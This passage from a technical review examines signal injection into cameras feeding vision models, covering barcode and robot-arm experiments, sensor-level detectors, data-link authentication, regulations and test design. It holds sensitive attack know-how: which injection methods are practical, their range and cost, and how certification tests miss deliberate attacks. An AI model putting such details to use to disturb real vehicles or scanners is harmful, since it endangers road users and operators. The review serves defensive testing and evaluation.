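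The formulas also assume that success at one moment has no effect on the next, and the simulated car's detections were dropped at random in a similar way. But an injected signal can stay on for the whole approach, so the detection failures it causes may come in long runs. Ren and colleagues, for example, held a false pattern in the same place over consecutive frames of a CCD camera. If a detector misses a sign in 60 per cent of frames at random, it misses ten frames in a row only 0.6 per cent of the time. If one continuous disturbance causes the misses, ten in a row may be normal. The results for printed patterns may therefore make driving systems look better protected against injection than they are.

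### The barcode trial

Scanners usually have fewer stages between the picture and the action than vehicles do. Köhler and colleagues tested barcode scanning by placing a cardboard box with two barcodes in front of an industrial CCD camera, with an antenna three centimetres away. They lit the box like a warehouse with artificial ceiling lights and used the settings that the camera's automatic controls would choose there. For each combination of exposure time and gain, they recorded 500 frames normally and 500 while injecting random noise, then tried to read the barcodes with a widely used program.

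At the shortest exposure without amplification, the picture was so dark that the program found barcodes in only half of the normal frames. With better settings, it found them in more than 99 per cent. Under attack, the rate fell to 1 per cent in the worst case.

Longer exposures weakened the attack because they increased the contrast between the black bars and the white background. Köhler and colleagues report that higher gain also weakened it, contrary to their expectations. But the worst case combined the shortest exposure with the highest gain they tested, so the effect of gain is less clear than the effect of exposure.

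The program failed to read barcodes but did not read false ones. The harm depends on how long each box stays in view. The camera took 30 frames a second. If each frame has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, a box has a 3 per cent chance of being read if it is in view for a tenth of a second and a 95 per cent chance if it is in view for ten seconds. An attack would therefore disrupt a fast conveyor much more than a worker holding a box under a scanner. Köhler and colleagues also suggest that an attack could corrupt a warehouse's inventory, but their trial did not test what the warehouse software would do with unread boxes.

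A false code, such as the QR codes that Ren and colleagues injected, is more dangerous than an unread one because nothing appears to have gone wrong. The false code is complete and valid, so a check for reading errors does not detect it.

### Medical, baggage, document and face scanners

Published evidence on other scanners is uneven. In medical imaging, the closest result also comes from Ren and colleagues, who used false patterns to mislead a cancer-detection model. Their attack applies to a microscope with a CCD camera, not to the large machines that scan a patient's body.

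Research on medical scanners has concentrated on ordinary hacking. In *Know Your Enemy*, Mahler, Nissim and colleagues (2018) judged CT scanners at greatest risk of cyber-attack because of their central role in emergency care. *A New Methodology for Information Security Risk Assessment for Medical Devices* (2020) lists radio interference with an MRI scanner as a possible attack in its risk assessment, but does not test it experimentally. MRI scanners work by measuring radio signals, which is why hospitals put them in shielded rooms.

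None of the camera studies described earlier tested a baggage X-ray machine or a document scanner. The attacks on CCD cameras are a reason to test document scanners, since some contain CCD sensors, but their circuits may respond differently. Baggage machines detect X-rays with other hardware, so results from ordinary cameras are weak evidence about them.

There is more evidence for face scanners. The row-loss attack by Jiang and colleagues disrupted face detection, and Fitzsimmons and Czajka interfered with face matching on a phone. Neither result shows how often a door controlled by a face scanner would open for the wrong person or stay shut for the right one.

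### Repeat scans and human operators

An attacker at the roadside has only a few seconds to interfere with a passing car's camera, but the car must also decide quickly, because at 30 miles an hour it travels more than 13 metres in a second. A scanner stays in one place, so an attacker may be able to leave a device nearby, and the scanner often relies on a single sensor. But it can usually scan again, and a wrong result may cause only a delay.

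Scanning again helps if the disturbance has stopped or changes from frame to frame, as the random noise did in the barcode trial. A steady false pattern produces the same wrong result on every scan, and that agreement could make the result look more trustworthy.

An operator can notice a purple stripe and ask for another scan, but may not notice a false image that looks plausible. Most of the falsified cell images fooled the volunteers in Ren's experiment. Radiology Today's *Hackers Can Fool Radiologists and AI Software by Manipulating Lung Cancer Scan* reports that researchers at Ben-Gurion University added and removed lung cancers in CT scans and deceived both radiologists and diagnostic software. The researchers altered the scan data rather than injecting a signal into the scanner, so the result concerns only what a person can see in the finished image.

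### The same success rate with different damage

A test of the complete system can still miss differences in harm if it records only whether the task succeeded. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (Suh, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied π0.5 and GR00T, two AI models that control robot arms, by making one of the robot's two cameras either go black or keep sending the same old picture. These were faults, not attacks, though severe row loss can also leave part of an old picture in the frame.

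The comparison is clearest for GR00T without information about the robot's joint positions. When the wrist camera was faulty from the start, the model completed none of its simulated tasks, whether the picture was black or frozen. But the arm exceeded a joint's speed limit in 18 per cent of attempts with the black picture and 90 per cent with the frozen one. Strong contact forces lasting several steps occurred in a third of attempts with the frozen picture and none with the black one.

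When the model also received the joint positions, its success rate was 8 per cent with the black picture and zero with the frozen one. The arm broke a speed limit in 3.3 per cent of attempts with the black picture and 82.0 per cent with the frozen one. With the frozen picture, the arm's movements were almost normal at first, but they went wrong as the arm moved and the picture became increasingly out of date.

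Frozen pictures were worse than black ones in some respects, but they led to fewer dropped objects. When the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed on an object, GR00T dropped it in 6.7 per cent of attempts with a black picture and 4.0 per cent with a frozen one. A factory worried about injuries might therefore rank the two faults differently from one worried about breakages.

Suh and colleagues also ran ten trials per fault on a real arm that had to put a block in a bowl. The arm succeeded nine times when the camera overlooking the scene went black, but in two of those trials it touched something it should not have. It failed every time with either fault in the wrist camera. In simulation, frozen pictures tended to push the joints towards the limits of their range, but the real arm did not consistently repeat this, so the simulated percentages do not predict how other robots will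 behave. They do show that a robot can succeed equally often under two disturbances but with very different risks of injury or damage.

### Distance, cost and skill

All of this matters only if an attacker can get the signal into the camera. Xiao and colleagues rated published attacks on many kinds of sensor by the knowledge they required, their maximum range, and the cost and size of the equipment.

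Lasers aimed at light sensors were the most practical method. They work at long range and require little knowledge of the sensor, and some of the devices were hand-held and cost less than 100 dollars. But a single setup does not always have all of these advantages. Keeping the beam on a small target at long range often requires a fixed mount, and some of the experiments used equipment worth more than 5,000 dollars.

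Most attacks with radio waves were much less practical. They required knowledge of the particular sensor, many worked only within ten centimetres, and much of the equipment was too bulky to carry and cost more than 5,000 dollars. Acoustic attacks on motion sensors reached further, but also required knowledge of the sensor and usually an amplifier. Zhang, Luo and colleagues add that background noise, shielding and the way a sensor is mounted can make attacks with sound or radio waves unreliable.

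The distance ratings give the furthest distance at which each attack has been demonstrated. They don't measure how often the attack works at that distance or how it affects a vision model, but they still suggest which threats to investigate first. A device that works only within a few centimetres is a more plausible threat to an unattended scanner or a parked car than to a passing car, whereas a laser can reach a moving car from the roadside.

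### Attacks outside research

These two surveys and the attack papers by Köhler's and Ren's teams report no confirmed case of signal injection against a vision system outside research. Köhler and colleagues cite a 2019 newspaper article about Hong Kong protesters who used lasers in confrontations with police, but they do not discuss whether the lasers affected any cameras.

The absence of reports is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Most people who saw purple stripes in a picture would suspect a loose cable, and an attack that leaves no mark on the camera is hard to confirm afterwards. On the other hand, attackers may have little reason to try, because covering the lens is cheaper than any of the rated attacks.

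The practical limits may also change. Xiao and colleagues point out that many experiments used general-purpose laboratory instruments that can do far more than the attack requires, so smaller and cheaper equipment might be enough. They also note that raising the power makes equipment larger, more expensive and more dangerous to the attacker. But a car or an industrial scanner can stay in service for well over ten years, and the distances measured in laboratories today may not hold for that long.

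## Detecting and blocking injection at the sensor

A manufacturer can make a camera harder to disturb, or have it raise an alarm when disturbed. In the notation o = C(R(T(s, a))), the first approach changes T, and the second can discard a picture before it reaches the model C. A test of the model alone gives the same score whether or not the camera has these defences.

There is little research on sensor defences. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024), in another survey titled *SoK*, reviewed 42 security papers on the cameras of autonomous vehicles and found none that dealt only with defending the sensor. The sensor defences they found came from papers that also presented an attack.

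### Shielding and filtering

A metal case weakens radio waves before they reach the wiring inside. The effect depends on the metal's thickness and any gaps, and a camera needs at least one gap to let light reach the photodiodes. In their paper on CCD sensors, Köhler and colleagues considered covering the gap with a fine metal mesh, but this makes the picture worse and gives only limited protection. A closed case also traps heat, and a warmer CCD produces more dark current, the charge that builds up in a pixel without any light. Adding shielding to a finished camera is expensive and sometimes impossible.

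Partial shielding can still help, especially on the data link. If a shield cuts the interfering voltage to a tenth, a disturbance that would have shifted a pixel by 100 levels in analogue readout still shifts it by 10. On a digital wire, the same reduction may leave the disturbance too weak to make the receiver misread anything, so the picture doesn't change. However, the shielding in ordinary products is often inadequate, as the row-loss attacks on sealed products showed.

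An electronic filter passes the frequencies a circuit needs and weakens the others. Camera circuits carry millions of pixel values in a fraction of a second, so their filters have to pass a wide range of frequencies. An optical filter can be more selective, like the infrared filter that defeated the spinning lights, but it makes the camera somewhat less sensitive in the dark.

### Pixels that should stay dark

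A program that looks for interference usually has no undisturbed picture to compare against. A dummy sensor, which is a copy of the real one without the light-sensitive part, can help. Any signal from the copy must be interference, and the processor can subtract it from the real reading. Köhler and colleagues expect this to double the size and price of an image sensor, and the copy might not respond to interference exactly as the original does.

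Zhang and colleagues use optically black pixels as a reference. Many sensors already have these covered pixels at the edge of the chip. The sensor exposes and reads them together with the other pixels in their row, so interference with the row should disturb both. In their experiments, the standard deviation of the covered pixels' values averaged 1.5 without an attack and 40.4 with one.

The detector raises an alarm if

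K > θ

where K is the value of a covered pixel and θ is a threshold. Without an attack, K is only noise. If N(x) is the probability that the noise is no greater than x, and ε is the false alarm rate that the designer will accept for each reading, the threshold should satisfy

N(θ) = 1 − ε

The paper prints N(θ) = ε, but with a small ε this would raise an alarm at almost every pixel. The threshold has to be strict because a frame has many rows. If each row of a clean frame had a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding it, about 86 per cent of clean frames from a sensor with 1,944 rows would raise an alarm.

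Zhang's team tested the rule on four CMOS sensors, using the standard deviation of the covered pixels instead of single values. The table gives two measures of accuracy. The area under the curve is the chance that a random attacked frame scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The equal error rate is the share of attacked frames the detector misses when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags the same share of clean frames.

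| Sensor | Columns of covered pixels | Area under the curve | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OV5647 | 16 | 0.996 | 0.027 |
| IMX219 | 16 | 0.980 | 0.042 |
| IMX708 | 4 | 0.992 | 0.009 |
| IMX378 | 4 | 0.991 | 0.012 |

The paper's abstract gives 0.027 as the lowest equal error rate, but two of the sensors had lower rates. On the OV5647, single pixel values worked about as well as the standard deviation, with an equal error rate of 0.025. The rate rose to 0.108 with one column of covered pixels instead of 16.

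The team tested the sensors in a laboratory, attached to a Raspberry Pi. On the OV5647, they varied the antenna's distance (5 to 20 centimetres) and angle, the cable's length, and the sensor's temperature (14 to 50 °C). At 20 centimetres the covered pixels looked normal, but the picture had no visible stripes either. Manufacturers seldom give users access to the real covered pixels, so the team covered ordinary ones with opaque material instead. The two kinds should differ only in their cover, but the team did not check this.

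The method needs no new hardware, and checking a frame took 0.000135 seconds on the Raspberry Pi, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for a neural network the team tried for the same job. But the sensor's manufacturer has to build the check into the camera's image processing or release the pixel values. According to Zhang and colleagues, a leading sensor manufacturer and a vendor, both unnamed, have confirmed that this is feasible.

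### What the claimed guarantee assumes

Zhang and colleagues describe the method as having a "provable security guarantee". If interference raises a covered pixel by δ, that row goes unnoticed with probability N(θ − δ). If the interference affects r rows, the probability that all of them go unnoticed is

N(θ − δ)^r

Suppose each row has a 90 per cent chance of going unnoticed. For 50 rows together, the chance is only about 0.5 per cent.

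This calculation assumes that the rows are independent. Rows on the same power supply may share some of their noise, and in the extreme case 50 rows would provide no more information than one. The formula also assumes that interference raises the pixel values, but the CCD experiments showed that it can lower them too. The standard deviation can respond to changes in either direction, but the formula does not cover it. The designer also has to know how the noise behaves throughout the camera's life, and Zhang and colleagues leave the effects of ageing to future work.

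The team also calculates that an attack has a chance of about 9 × 10⁻⁴⁸ of escaping notice in all 30 frames of one second. They raise the 2.7 per cent miss rate to the 30th power, which assumes the frames are independent. But if the detector misses a steady disturbance in one frame, it may well miss it in the next for the same reason.

False alarms are a more immediate problem. At 30 frames a second, a rate of 2.7 per cent means about 49 false alarms a minute. Zhang and colleagues suggest a majority vote over several frames. If the detector splits the video into groups of five frames and requires alarms on at least three, and false alarms are independent, the vote will produce a false alarm about every 15 minutes. It will also delay a real alarm by about a sixth of a second. Even four false alarms an hour are too many for a car that stops at each one, so a practical system would need a stricter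 threshold or a longer vote.

The detector is designed for electromagnetic interference with CMOS sensors, not for lasers or lens shaking, which do not brighten pixels under an opaque cover. Zhang and colleagues add that the method may not transfer directly to CCDs, where interference affects individual pixels rather than rows.

For CCDs, Köhler and colleagues propose occasionally taking a frame with the shortest possible exposure, at unpredictable times. Such a frame should be almost black, so a bright pattern in it suggests interference. This needs only new software, but each test frame replaces a useful picture. With one test frame a second, a camera running at 30 frames a second would lose about 3 per cent of its pictures. The method can also raise false alarms in strong sunlight, when even the shortest exposure collects some light.

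### Defences against light

The random row order that Yan and colleagues propose would break up the stripes from a flickering light. If a sensor has 1,000 rows and a flash reaches 20 of them, the normal order leaves a band 20 rows high, which could cover a small traffic light. In random order, the flash brightens 20 rows scattered across the picture, and on average fewer than one of them crosses the traffic light.

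Starting the rows in random order requires a new sensor design and would probably give a worse picture of anything that moves. If the sensor starts its 1,000 rows over 30 milliseconds, neighbouring rows normally start 0.03 milliseconds apart. In random order, the average gap between neighbours is 10 milliseconds. A car that crosses the picture at 500 pixels a second moves five pixels in that time, so its edges would look ragged. A vision model trained on ordinary pictures might need retraining.

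Blinding calls for a different remedy. High-dynamic-range cameras, which are common in cars, can combine long and short exposures of the same scene. The short exposure may keep some detail where the long one has turned white. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues cited these cameras as an example of existing technology that can also reduce the effect of a blinding attack.

Software can also look for stripes. In their study of rolling shutters, Köhler and colleagues added a small stripe detector to the first layer of an object detector's network. It correctly classified over 98.8 per cent of 3,560 test frames and added almost no computing time. The team used only simulated frames with stripes from one camera, so the result may not hold for other cameras or real attacks.

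### A second camera

A system with a second camera can compare the two cameras' images. Köhler and colleagues recommend using a different sensor model for the second camera, since it is less likely to react to the same interference. But they judge that extra cameras add considerable cost for little security, because an attacker can target both.

Comparing the pictures from two cameras can reveal that one is wrong, but not which one. A third camera allows a majority vote, which works only if the same disturbance doesn't affect two of the three. Pictures from cameras in different positions can also differ when there is no attack, for instance when a lorry blocks the view of only one. Other kinds of sensor provide a more independent check, but Xiao and colleagues conclude that combining sensors cannot completely defend against these attacks.

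### Checks on the data link

CSI-2, a standard from the industry body MIPI Alliance, is the usual link between image sensors and processors in cars. In 2021, the alliance added safety functions to it. The MIPI Alliance's *MIPI CSE Adds Functional Safety to Automotive Image Sensor Data Streams* describes three checks:

- The sensor calculates a 32-bit check number from the image data, and the processor repeats the calculation to detect errors.
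- A frame counter reveals missing or repeated frames.
- A message counter and a time limit reveal that the transmission has stopped.

These checks are meant for faults. The method of calculating the check number is not secret, so a correct number doesn't prove that the data came from the sensor. Version 2.0, which the MIPI Alliance's *MIPI CSE* dates to April 2024, adds security. The sensor and the processor share a secret key k, and the sensor uses it to calculate a tag t from the image data m:

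t = MAC(k, m)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a tag sent with the data. The processor recalculates the tag from the data it receives. If the data changed on the way, the two tags will almost certainly differ.

According to the MIPI Alliance's *MIPI Camera Security Framework*, this protection runs from the sensor chip to the processor chip. It cannot detect changes made before the sensor calculates the tag. In the earlier example, a pixel should read 511. If interference adds a twentieth of the maximum voltage before digitisation, the converter produces 562, the sensor calculates a valid tag for that value, and the processor accepts it. If the value instead changes from 511 to 562 on the link, the tag no longer matches and the processor can reject the data. Light through the lens and a falsely moved stabiliser also act before the sensor calculates the tag, so the false pictures they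 cause carry valid tags.

Authentication also detects damage but does not repair it. In the row-loss attack, the link's ordinary checksums already detected the damaged rows, but the processor left them out of the image. Adding an authentication tag makes no difference if the software handles a failed check the same way.

Manufacturers can choose how often the sensor sends a tag and whether to protect all or only part of the image. More protection takes more processing time and power, and the extra heat can increase the sensor's noise. The framework secured only the image data until December 2025, when the MIPI Alliance extended it to the commands that control the camera (*What's New in MIPI Security*). Only alliance members can access the specifications, which makes it harder for outside researchers to examine them.

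### What to do after an alarm

Neither Zhang's team nor Köhler's tested what a machine should do once a detector raises an alarm. The right response depends on how long the alarm lasts and what the machine can do without the camera.

A car can skip a single suspect frame, because at 30 miles an hour and 30 frames a second it travels about 45 centimetres before the next one. If the alarm continues, the car can give the camera less weight, rely more on radar and LiDAR, slow down and leave a larger gap. At a junction, it should not assume that the light is green. A vision model trained on simulated attacks might help while the alarm lasts. If the remaining sensors cannot do the camera's job, the car should hand over to an attentive driver or stop somewhere safe.

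The software should not simply repeat the last good picture. In the experiments on robot arms, a frozen picture often led to more dangerous movements than a black one. Every later stage needs to receive a warning when the picture is missing or out of date.

Attacks are probably so rare that nearly all alarms will be false or have an innocent cause, such as a loose cable. An emergency stop on a motorway after every alarm could therefore cause more accidents than it prevents. It would also let anyone who can trigger the alarm stop the car. That is a reason to slow down in stages and to save the raw data for later investigation.

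Scanners have safer options. A warehouse can set the parcel aside and scan it with a different device, and a laboratory can examine the sample under another microscope. An access gate can stay shut while a guard checks the visitor's identity, as long as it still opens from the inside in an emergency.

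## Whether robustness evaluations should include sensor injection

Sensor defences reduce the number of false pictures that reach a vision model, but some can still get through. The argument for testing models on such pictures rests on four premises:

1. Outside signals can corrupt a camera's picture.
2. Corrupted pictures can cause errors that matter.
3. Existing tests miss those errors.
4. A useful test is affordable.

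### How well the premises hold up

Laboratory experiments have established the first premise, but critics can fairly ask whether it matters outside the laboratory. Most attacks with radio waves worked only within centimetres. In their paper on detection, Zhang and colleagues estimate that doubling the distance takes about four times the transmitted power. By that rule, going from 5 centimetres to 5 metres takes about 10,000 times the power. This is a good reason to give radio attacks on moving cars a low priority. Distance matters less for lasers, or for a scanner that an attacker can stand beside. Cameras also lose rows of pixels without any attacker, for example because of a bad cable, so a test on striped images would be useful even to a manufacturer that isn't worried about attacks.

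The second premise is hard to establish for cars. In one simulation, the car stopped at every stop sign even though adversarial patterns often hid the sign from its detector. Xiao and colleagues add that neural networks can often tolerate limited corruption by using the undamaged information. This protection is incomplete but may be good enough. Nobody appears to have measured how often an injected signal makes a self-driving car brake or steer wrongly. The premise is stronger for scanners, where a false reading can lead almost directly to a wrong action.

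Existing model tests cover only some effects of sensor injection. Collections of common corruptions include blur and noise but not lost rows, and the usual digital adversarial tests exclude most injected images. Hardware and safety tests may cover the rest, depending on what the rules require.

A simulated test could do harm if people trust it too much. In the study of robot arms, real stripes were far more damaging than simulated ones, so a model that passes the test may still fail on real stripes. The test is still useful for finding weaknesses, because a failure on realistic stripes gives the developer something to investigate.

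### What the rules require

*UN Regulation No. 10* (2019) is the basic electromagnetic compatibility (EMC) rule for cars in Europe and many other countries. Laboratories expose vehicles and components to radio waves, using methods from the ISO 11452 series for components. The product passes if its "immunity related functions", which include braking, active steering and blind spot systems, do not degrade.

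A newer version, the 07 series of amendments, took effect on 17 June 2025. Applus+ Laboratories' *Key Changes in ECE R.10 Revision 007* (2025) lists changes including a wider frequency range, pulses that imitate radar, and failure criteria for automated driving systems. The Council of the European Union's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) says the wider range is meant to ensure robustness to modern mobile services, and does not give deliberate attacks as a reason.

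In June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted a supplement that adds a test with the automated driving system active, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R10* (2026). UN amendments usually take some months to enter into force. GlobalAutoRegs also summarises an April draft that allowed other methods if the driving system cannot run in the laboratory. It reports that in September the UN's working group on electromagnetic compatibility was still discussing how to conduct these tests.

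The equivalent standard for medical devices is IEC 60601-1-2 (fourth edition 2014, amended 2020). It requires a device to remain safe and keep its "essential performance" under the disturbances that the manufacturer can reasonably expect where the device is used. A diagnostic model's accuracy therefore matters for this test only if it is part of the device's essential performance.

Deliberate attacks on cars fall under UN Regulation 155, which requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks and test their countermeasures. Its list of threats includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, for example by using a magnet on a gearbox sensor, which is signal injection in the broad sense. The standard ISO/SAE 21434 describes the engineering process, including how to rate the feasibility of an attack, but prescribes no technical solution. A carmaker could therefore rate injection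 into a camera as infeasible and never test a vision model on images altered this way.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any fault, such as low sun dazzling a camera. It includes weaknesses in sensors and algorithms but excludes cybersecurity threats. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers unsafe behaviour caused by errors in a vehicle's AI and addresses safety rather than security.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient both to errors and to outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs, and it mentions inputs designed to make a model err. These requirements were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that amendments postponing them are in force. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as biometrics,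 and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products.

Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval laws. The European Commission must take the act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. A barcode scanner is not normally a high-risk system.

The US standards institute NIST publishes a voluntary taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, including a 2025 edition. An injected signal that makes a deployed model err fits the taxonomy's category of evasion attacks, which includes physical attacks. The taxonomy gives testers a shared vocabulary but does not set a pass mark.

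| Rule or guidance | Deliberate injection | Model behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 10, ISO 11452 | No | Only through the vehicle functions monitored |
| IEC 60601-1-2 | No | Only as part of essential performance |
| UN Regulation 155, ISO/SAE 21434 | Yes, through risk assessment | No specific test |
| ISO 21448 | No | Yes |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Not its main subject | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, in general terms | Yes |
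| NIST taxonomy | Yes, as a form of evasion | Yes, but as guidance only |

None of these documents requires testing a vision model on injected images. The third premise therefore holds for the written requirements, although some manufacturers may run such tests privately.

### Why passing an EMC test does not settle the matter

UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires that electric and magnetic fields not impair the system. Manufacturers demonstrate this by meeting Regulation 10, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2024). This approach is reasonable for ordinary interference, such as signals from phones and radio masts.

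The regulation defines immunity in relation to "specified" disturbances, with set ranges and strengths, but an attacker does not have to stay within them. The test also exposes a whole vehicle to a fairly even field, whereas an attacker can hold a source a few centimetres from one cable. Laser and sound attacks fall outside the test.

Even within the tested range, the result depends on which functions are monitored and what counts as failure, which the laboratory and the manufacturer agree on before the test. If the camera faces a blank wall, the test can't show whether the detector would miss a pedestrian, and a coloured stripe may not affect any monitored function. The new test with the driving system active should reduce this problem. But a car that has stopped detecting pedestrians could still pass if the only criterion is that the system stays switched on.

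Brief exposures can miss occasional errors too. Suppose a laboratory applies each signal for two seconds to a camera that records 30 frames a second, and the interference spoils 1 per cent of frames at random. The chance of seeing even one spoiled frame is

1 − 0.99^60, or about 45 per cent

The UN's working group discussed the minimum exposure time at its September 2026 meeting.

Software updates create a further difficulty. The 2019 version of Regulation 10 distinguishes vehicle types by features such as the engine compartment, the general wiring and the main material of the body. The 2026 supplement adds whether the vehicle has an automated driving system. A manufacturer could replace the vision model without changing any of these, so the old EMC result might remain valid even if the new model responds differently to the same disturbed image.

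Zhang and colleagues conclude that EMC standards are not sufficient against deliberate attacks, because earlier attacks succeeded on systems that met them. This is sound as a general warning, but the commercial products in the published camera experiments were mostly phones, dashcams and security cameras. The experiments therefore do not show how easily an attacker could disturb a camera built into an approved car.

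### Three levels of test

A tester can use simulated pictures, pictures recorded during real attacks, or authorised attacks on the complete product.

| Test | What it can show | Cost | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated effects | Which disturbances make a model fail | 0.49 seconds per picture for stripes | Whether a signal can cause the disturbance, and how often |
| Recorded attack images | How models handle the real output of a particular camera | 96 seconds per picture in one laboratory, plus equipment | Other cameras, scenes and signals; the machine's reaction |
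| Complete hardware | Whether a signal leads to a wrong action | A whole product, a shielded room or closed track, and legal permission | Rare failures and untested conditions |

Recording attacked images is much slower than simulating them, but other laboratories could reuse the recorded images if somebody published them. When Zhang and colleagues built their simulator, they found no open collection of attacked images and had to make their own.

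A recorded collection can also mislead if its makers select pictures by whether the attack worked. For a comparison of detection methods, Zhang and colleagues collected 90 attacked street scenes and confirmed that at least one of three object detectors made an error on each. This selection suits a study of whether a program can recognise harmful attacks, but it would be a poor basis for estimating how often attacks succeed, because it contains no attack that failed against all three detectors. A collection for testing models must also include attacks that cause no errors.

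Tests on complete hardware are the most realistic but can cover few conditions. Zhang's team could not test longer distances freely because of local limits on radio emissions and the power of their amplifier. A shielded room keeps the radio waves in, but it has no room for a motorway. The number of trials is another limit. If a car makes no mistake in n independent trials, the highest failure rate still compatible with that result, at 95 per cent confidence, is roughly

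3 ÷ n

Thirty faultless runs on a track are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10 per cent. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 faultless runs, which is realistic only in simulation.

### Who should do the testing

An injected signal causes a wrong action only if it disturbs the image, the model makes an error on that image, and the machine acts on the error. Disagreements about who should test for injection are largely about which of these steps matters most.

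Hardware engineers try to keep injected signals out of the image. If they succeeded completely, nobody would need to test models for injection, and a repair at the sensor protects every model that uses it. Xiao and colleagues encourage sensor designers to consider these weaknesses from the start, for instance by simulating how electromagnetic fields affect a circuit before it is built. They also examine defences in software. Shielding is never perfect, and sensors already in use are hard to redesign. For those sensors, Xiao and colleagues want the datasheet at least to acknowledge the weakness, so that companies using them know what to test.

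Model evaluation measures how often a model fails on disturbed pictures. Zhang and colleagues offer their simulator for this purpose, and it lets developers compare models without radio equipment. The case for including injection is that two models with equal scores on clean pictures can differ greatly on striped ones, which a buyer would want to know before choosing between them.

Testing on simulated effects is a sensible first screening for vision models. Developers often don't know which camera a customer will use, and a standard set of stripes, blurs and colour bands would test all models alike without requiring developers to handle attack equipment. But simulation alone cannot measure the risk of a product, which also depends on how often an attack produces these effects in its camera. Suppose camera A shows stripes in 1 per cent of frames during an attack and its model fails on 80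 per cent of those frames, while camera B shows stripes in 8 per cent and its model fails on 10 per cent. Both systems fail in 0.8 per cent of all frames, although in a simulated test A's model would fail eight times as often as B's.

The argument for testing only the complete system is that people are harmed by the car's behaviour, not by its detector's output. The EU regulation on fully automated vehicles similarly considers the whole driving system, supplementing tests with documents in which the manufacturer demonstrates that the system is free of unreasonable risk. The stop-sign experiments support this approach, since the detectors' error rates predicted the car's behaviour poorly. But a test of the whole car may not reveal why it failed, and it comes late, when changing a camera or a model is expensive. A car can also pass because its radar compensated for a weak vision model, and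 the same model may later be used in a cheaper car without radar.

The strongest argument is for including injection in model evaluations but not relying on them alone. Model tests should focus on effects that the product's camera could plausibly produce, and hardware tests should establish how often those effects occur. Tests of the complete system can then cover only the combinations that look dangerous.

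### A vehicle camera

If a car has radar and a forward-facing CMOS camera with a rolling shutter, a fixed lens and no stabiliser, its maker can leave blur caused by signal injection into a stabiliser out of the robustness evaluation. The evaluation should still cover lost rows, coloured bands, and stripes from flickering light.

Most of the testing belongs in simulation, because the car will meet many different scenes. The maker could take 300 five-second driving sequences, recorded as raw images with the car's own camera, and produce three versions of each, with stripes ranging from mild to severe. At 30 frames a second, that makes 135,000 striped images, which would take about 18 hours to compute at the published speed.

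The score should reflect the time available for braking. Missing a pedestrian in many consecutive frames is more dangerous than missing one in scattered frames, so the maker should record both the average precision and how long the tracker loses each pedestrian who is within stopping distance.

A smaller hardware test would then expose the camera, its cable and its processor to interference in a shielded room while the camera films a screen. If no rows go missing under any tested condition, lost rows become a lower priority, and the maker can put more effort into testing attacks with light, in both bright and dim surroundings. Finally, the maker can test the few worst cases with the whole car on a closed track, using a dummy pedestrian, to see whether the radar and the braking system make up for the camera's error.

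### A barcode scanner

The order should be different for a fixed scanner above a conveyor belt, because the complete product is small and the scene hardly changes. The action is easy to check because the tester knows the correct code on every parcel. Simulated stripes add little if the scanner has a CCD sensor, because published stripe simulators do not cover interference with its analogue readout.

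The tester can therefore start with the real scanner in a shielded room. This is quick, since Köhler and colleagues recorded only 33 seconds' worth of frames for each combination of camera settings in their barcode trial. A conveyor test should count results per parcel, not per frame.

Unread and misread parcels need separate limits, because workers can rescan an unread parcel but a misread one may go to the wrong city. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one parcel in 10,000 is misread, the tester needs to run about 30,000 parcels without a misreading, which takes a little over four hours at two parcels a second.

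The test should also include a false but valid code, which the tester can print and put in view of the camera. This measures whether the warehouse software detects a code that isn't on its list of expected parcels. This part of the test needs no signal injection, because the software receives the same string of digits whether the code is printed or injected.

### Publishing the test data

A public collection of attacked pictures would let researchers compare models and check one another's simulators. It could also help an attacker learn which disturbances a particular model handles badly. How much it would help the attacker depends on what is published with the pictures.

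Striped pictures and the published stripe simulators show the effect of an attack but not how to cause it. The settings that disturbed a particular product are more sensitive, especially if the manufacturer cannot repair units already sold. Some research papers already include such settings for their laboratory equipment, which weakens the case for keeping old results secret but does not justify publishing new ones for products in use.

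Zhang and colleagues released their code with what they call a "non-sensitive dataset". A shared test collection could similarly publish the pictures, the correct labels, the type of sensor and the severity of each disturbance. Testers could share the exact signal settings only with the manufacturer and laboratories authorised to repeat the test. They would also need to remove those settings from file names and image metadata.

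Some of the pictures should also stay private, because developers who train on the entire collection could get good scores without making their models more robust to new disturbances. An independent laboratory could keep these pictures and test submitted models on them.

Secrecy also has drawbacks, because buyers who are told only that a product passed cannot tell whether the test used mild or severe stripes, or how many trials it included. The manufacturer can publish the type of disturbance, the number of trials and the failure rate without revealing how to produce the signal. When a test finds a serious weakness in a product on sale, the tester should tell the manufacturer first and agree on a publication date, as security researchers commonly do with software flaws.
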